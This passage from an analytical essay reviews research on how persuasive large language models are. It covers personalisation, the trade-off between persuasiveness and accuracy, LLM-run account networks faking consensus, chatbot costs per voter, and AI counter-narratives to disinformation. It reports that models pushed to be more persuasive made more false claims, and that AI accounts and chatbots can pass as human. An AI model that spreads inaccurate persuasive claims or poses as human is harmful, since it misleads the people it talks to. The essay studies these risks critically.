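The effect a study finds also depends on the comparison, and will be larger if it compares well-matched messages with badly matched ones rather than with good generic ones. Suppose that Laura, who is arguing about school uniforms, cares mostly about cost. An argument about cost may persuade her only slightly more than a good general argument, but much more than one written for somebody who cares about tradition.

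The type of data could also matter. Salvi and colleagues suggest that personality traits or moral values would probably produce stronger effects than the six facts they used. Consistent with this, Matz and colleagues found an advantage using psychological profiles. But the UK experiments gave the LLM participants' views on the issue under discussion, and often their reasons. That information seems more useful for persuasion than someone's age or job, yet it helped very little.

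Long conversations may also make targeting less necessary. GPT-4 wrote so little in each debate that choosing the right argument for Laura may have mattered a lot. An LLM that makes 37 claims in a conversation can cover cost, tradition, discipline and bullying, and one of them may suit her. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people. An LLM can also respond to what Laura reveals as she talks, which is close to the situation Curto described. In that case even the "generic" LLM is adapting to her, and a list of facts about her adds little. No study discussed here has tested this explanation directly.

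An LLM may not need to understand someone especially well to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared humans with OpenAI's o3. Humans were better at planning what to reveal when they first had to work out what the other side knew and wanted. But o3 was more persuasive in open-ended conversations with people about their real values.

The studies also measure different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations.

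The second claim is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. Personalisation probably helps a little, but the best evidence suggests that it accounts for only a small part of an LLM's persuasiveness.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The methods that worked better than personalisation also made the models less accurate. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 factual claims, mostly with an LLM whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But when they told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that about 30% of its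 claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the team told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that an LLM asked for many facts runs out of good ones and starts making false claims. However, Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to supply facts made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

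People are poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were more alert. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. But they could tell that Claude was wrong only on questions where they were already fairly sure of the answer.

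## What does Gallotti say follows, and does the evidence support him?

In interviews, talks and statements between November 2023 and February 2026, Gallotti drew four practical conclusions. He thinks that networks of accounts run by LLMs could sway public opinion, that platforms should guard against this, that people can also use LLMs to answer disinformation, and that humans must stay critical and make the final decisions. The danger he describes throughout is people using AI to manipulate other people. He doesn't warn about AI systems that pursue their own aims.

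Gallotti held some of these views before the trial. The interview that Fondazione Bruno Kessler published first appeared in the newspaper *il T quotidiano* on 5 November 2023, six weeks before the team preregistered its experiment. In it, he called AI a very powerful tool for disinformation and said that people could use the same power against false stories. The trial's results later gave him a much better reason to hold the first view.

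### How he and others describe the trial

Gallotti's own summary was fairly careful. In the statement FBK published on 20 May 2025, he said GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans even with "only minimal personal information", and he specified that the 64.4% figure excluded ties.

The Washington Post reportedly quoted him that month as saying that GPT-4 was more persuasive even without personal data. The trial doesn't show this, since GPT-4's advantage without the data was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps he said "even with minimal data" and the newspaper printed "even without data". The claim could also come from the working paper, where Salvi and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 without personalisation "still outperforms humans", but added that the difference wasn't significant.

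A milder version of the same problem appears in FBK's *Speck&Tech 77 "Change my mind"*, an undated announcement of a talk Gallotti gave in Trentino, probably in the summer of 2025. According to the abstract, AI was often more persuasive than humans, "especially when using even minimal personal data". The word "especially" suggests that GPT-4 was also more persuasive without the data, and that the data helped. The 2026 correction put the second claim in doubt, but in 2025 the team still believed it had a significant result to support it.

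FBK's *Conversations with Machines* (2025), an account of Gallotti's appearance at the Wired Next Fest in Rovereto that October, contains bigger mistakes. The writer says GPT-4 was more persuasive "to the audience" in 64.4% of cases, but there was no audience, and each participant rated only their own agreement. The writer also claims people changed their minds more when they knew they were debating a machine. Nobody knew until the platform told them at the end, and the finding concerns only what people *believed* about their opponent.

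News sites mostly got the numbers wrong. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* presented 64% as the share of debates that GPT-4 won and the 81% increase in odds as an increase in probability. Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates* repeated the mistaken claim in the publisher's press release that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive".

### Could networks of LLM accounts sway public opinion?

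In May 2025 Gallotti told MIT Technology Review that networks of LLM-run accounts could now nudge public opinion. This is worth taking seriously because GPT-4 beat ordinary people in the trial when given six facts about its opponent and a short instruction. One operator can also run many copies of a model at once.

A network could also look like a crowd, which a single debater can't. Suppose Laura opens an online thread about school uniforms, and eight of the ten replies are arguments against them from one operator's accounts. She may conclude that most people oppose uniforms, even if none of the replies is brilliant. Castioni and colleagues suspected this illusion of majority among the retweets of 2020.

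The trial tested none of this. It paired each person with one opponent for about ten minutes. Salvi, Gallotti and their co-authors call the persuasiveness of LLMs "in the wild" an open question.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell AI-written group discussions from human ones. They had either GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B write counterparts to real Reddit discussions, under the same posts and with the same length and structure. They showed both versions side by side to 203 people, who had to pick the human one. People chose wrongly 39% of the time (34% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama).

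The team points out that the 39% error rate is above the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But blind guessing would give a 50% error rate, so people could still tell the difference to some extent. Those who did best mostly noticed style, such as a lack of sarcasm or an overly formal tone.

The fakes might be harder to spot on a real forum, where readers don't know one is present and have no real discussion next to it for comparison, or easier, because readers and platforms can check an account's history. The researchers gave the models only minimal instructions, and both models are now old, so a determined operator could probably do better. The larger gap is that Bouleimen and colleagues didn't measure anyone's opinions. They warn that "AI swarms" could create a false consensus, but their experiment shows only that the text is fairly convincing as human writing.

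In a one-to-one conversation, passing as human may not matter much. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition. It introduced itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. The chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the effect differed by 0.00 between the two introductions, with a standard error of 0.033. Going by the 95% interval, labelling the chatbot as an AI could have removed at most a little under a fifth of the effect. A label would matter more for a fake crowd, which persuades by seeming to be many people. Someone who realises that eight replies come from one operator's software learns nothing from them about what most people think.

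An operator also has to get people to pay attention. Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. If an operator approaches $N$ people, a share $r$ of them engage, and a share $a$ of those change their minds, the number persuaded is

$$N \times r \times a$$

Most experiments measure only $a$, because they pay people to engage. If a chatbot persuaded 20% of the people who talked to it, but only 1% of those approached agreed to talk, it would win over two of every thousand approached. An advertisement that reached 30% of people and persuaded 10% of those who saw it would win over thirty in every thousand.

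Using simulations, Chen and colleagues estimated the real cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. They still concluded that chatbots weren't yet a substantial threat, because campaigns can reach large numbers of people much more easily with traditional methods. In their experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Both the chatbot and the human video retained more than half of their effect on immigration views five weeks later.

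Chatbots have improved since then. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots moved opinion about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did. All else equal, including the cost of starting a conversation, an improvement of that size would reduce the estimate to roughly $32 to $49 per voter. But a more persuasive chatbot still can't persuade people who never open the chat. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes the same limit in two later studies, which paid participants to engage, whereas real users might ignore a chatbot.

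A network of accounts can partly avoid this problem by posting where people already read. But then Laura sees a few short comments while scrolling, instead of having the long exchange in which LLMs have shown their largest advantage. Gallotti is probably right that someone could build such a network, but whether it would noticeably move public opinion is a separate question, and the answer is still unknown.

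### What should platforms do?

In the FBK statement, Gallotti, speaking for the research team, said that platforms and social media should take these threats seriously and strengthen their safeguards against AI-driven persuasion. The article has nearly the same sentence. He didn't name any particular safeguard, such as labeling or removing AI accounts, checking that users are human, or restricting the use of personal data. He also didn't say what the companies that make LLMs should do.

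Carlos Carrasco-Farré was more specific in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain about the trial. He said the authors recommend that platforms and regulators identify, monitor and, if necessary, limit the use of LLMs for persuasion in sensitive contexts. The proposal is reasonable, but it goes further than the article, where the authors ask platforms for countermeasures without describing them.

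The choice matters because some safeguards would probably do little. Labels would help against fake crowds, but Chen and colleagues' result suggests that labels wouldn't weaken a good argument much. Restricting personal data would protect privacy, but in the large UK experiments personalisation increased an LLM's effect by only about 5%.

Finding coordinated networks looks more promising. In the 2023 interview, Gallotti said that AI and the mathematics of complex networks can help show whether false stories come from a deliberate campaign. He added that some communities had learned to coin new words to avoid detection. LLMs make such evasion easier, since every account can word the same message differently. Investigators then have to rely more on when accounts post and how they are connected, which requires data from the platforms.

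The most detailed demands come from Global Disinformation Index, one of Gallotti's partners in AI4TRUST. Its *Very Large Online Platforms decide what counts as systemic risk research* (2026) calls for decisions on researchers' data requests within 60 days, technical access for approved outside detection systems, and audits of how platforms amplify content. One research group had recorded the outcomes of 34 requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms had rejected 14 of them. Gallotti may not agree with all of the organisation's recommendations. They would help researchers find networks of accounts, but not private conversations between a person and a chatbot.

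Gallotti's later remarks were mostly about tools and cooperation. At an event in Brussels on 2 December 2025, he discussed the European Democracy Shield, an EU initiative to protect democratic processes from manipulation. FBK (2025) quotes him as saying that "the tools already exist" thanks to projects such as AI4TRUST. That is a little optimistic, because AI4TRUST's platform was still a tested prototype. The tools also look for manipulated or misleading content, but most of the claims that LLMs made in the UK experiments were accurate, so a filter for falsehoods would miss much of what persuades people.

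He spoke in Brussels again on 4 February 2026, at a debate organised by the news outlet Euractiv. According to *AI & Disinformation* (2026), a summary by the Basque government's Brussels office (Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea), he said that cooperation between European projects had brought shared infrastructure closer. The panel agreed that most disinformation is legal, so someone still has to decide what to do after detecting it. Most speakers thought that restricting AI tools in election campaigns would be unrealistic. They preferred making synthetic content traceable and supervising political advertising and recommendation algorithms. The summary doesn't attribute those preferences to Gallotti.

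### Can LLMs counter disinformation?

Gallotti's most hopeful proposal is to have LLMs write personalised counter-narratives, which answer misleading messages in a way that suits the reader. In the FBK statement, he said these could educate "bystanders" who might otherwise believe misleading content. He added that FBK was pursuing this through AI4TRUST and that early results were encouraging, with conspiracy beliefs falling after people talked with AI.

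The results almost certainly didn't come from AI4TRUST, though a reader would naturally assume they did. The article by Salvi, Gallotti and their co-authors has nearly the same sentence about promising results, and cites an outside experiment for it. The Italian statement, FBK's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale (IA) è diventata più convincente degli esseri umani nei dibattiti?* (2025), is even closer to the article's wording, but adds the reference to AI4TRUST in front. The project's main products were a toolbox for analysing content and a dashboard for monitoring it, neither of which holds conversations with believers.

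The outside experiment is strong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. They suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the counter-evidence was too weak and too general. The dialogues reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would finish at 64, which is a large change for a short conversation but still leaves them leaning towards the theory.

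Rand told Nieman Lab about a follow-up in which the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief, and it still worked. This suggests that fact-checkers could use counter-narratives openly, but also that a warning may not protect people from a manipulative chatbot.

Costello and colleagues' experiment involved believers who had agreed to a conversation, while Gallotti wants to reach bystanders who come across a misleading post. Bystanders may be easier to persuade because they are less committed, but they may also scroll past the reply. A fact-checker's chatbot has the same trouble reaching people as a propagandist's. Since every dialogue about a conspiracy theory was personalised, the experiment also can't show how much the personalisation contributed. A well-written general answer might work nearly as well and would be much easier to check.

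Accuracy is a further difficulty, because it traded off against persuasiveness in the UK experiments. A propagandist may not care about this, but spreading false claims defeats the purpose of fact-checking. An LLM that writes counter-narratives should therefore be judged on accuracy first, even if that makes it less persuasive. The field is still young. In July 2026, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) were still setting out what researchers need to study, in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*.

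### Can people stay critical and keep the last word?

Gallotti said at the Wired Next Fest that "if the machine cannot be critical, we have to be." He meant that an LLM produces language statistically from its training data, so readers have to judge it themselves. Alfio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Milan who shared the stage with him, argued that everyone should therefore learn how these systems generate text.

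This advice is sensible but probably offers weak protection, because participants in the later experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The results from quiz takers who talked to Claude suggest that knowing the subject helps more than general suspicion. Lessons of the kind Ferrara proposes may still be useful, since none of these experiments tested them.

Gallotti's case for professional checkers is stronger. In 2023 he said that human reviewers should make the final decision because machines don't understand context and so misread some messages. He added that ChatGPT could explain Socrates only as well as a high-school student. That comparison is out of date, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. AI4TRUST's own tool for detecting signs of manipulation in text made many mistakes, and a person should be answerable for labelling a citizen's post as disinformation.

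Human checking takes time. AI4TRUST gathered more than a billion entries. If a filter passed on only one in 10,000, checkers would have 100,000 items to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Human checkers can make the final decision only on the small share of content they see, and the AI selects that share.
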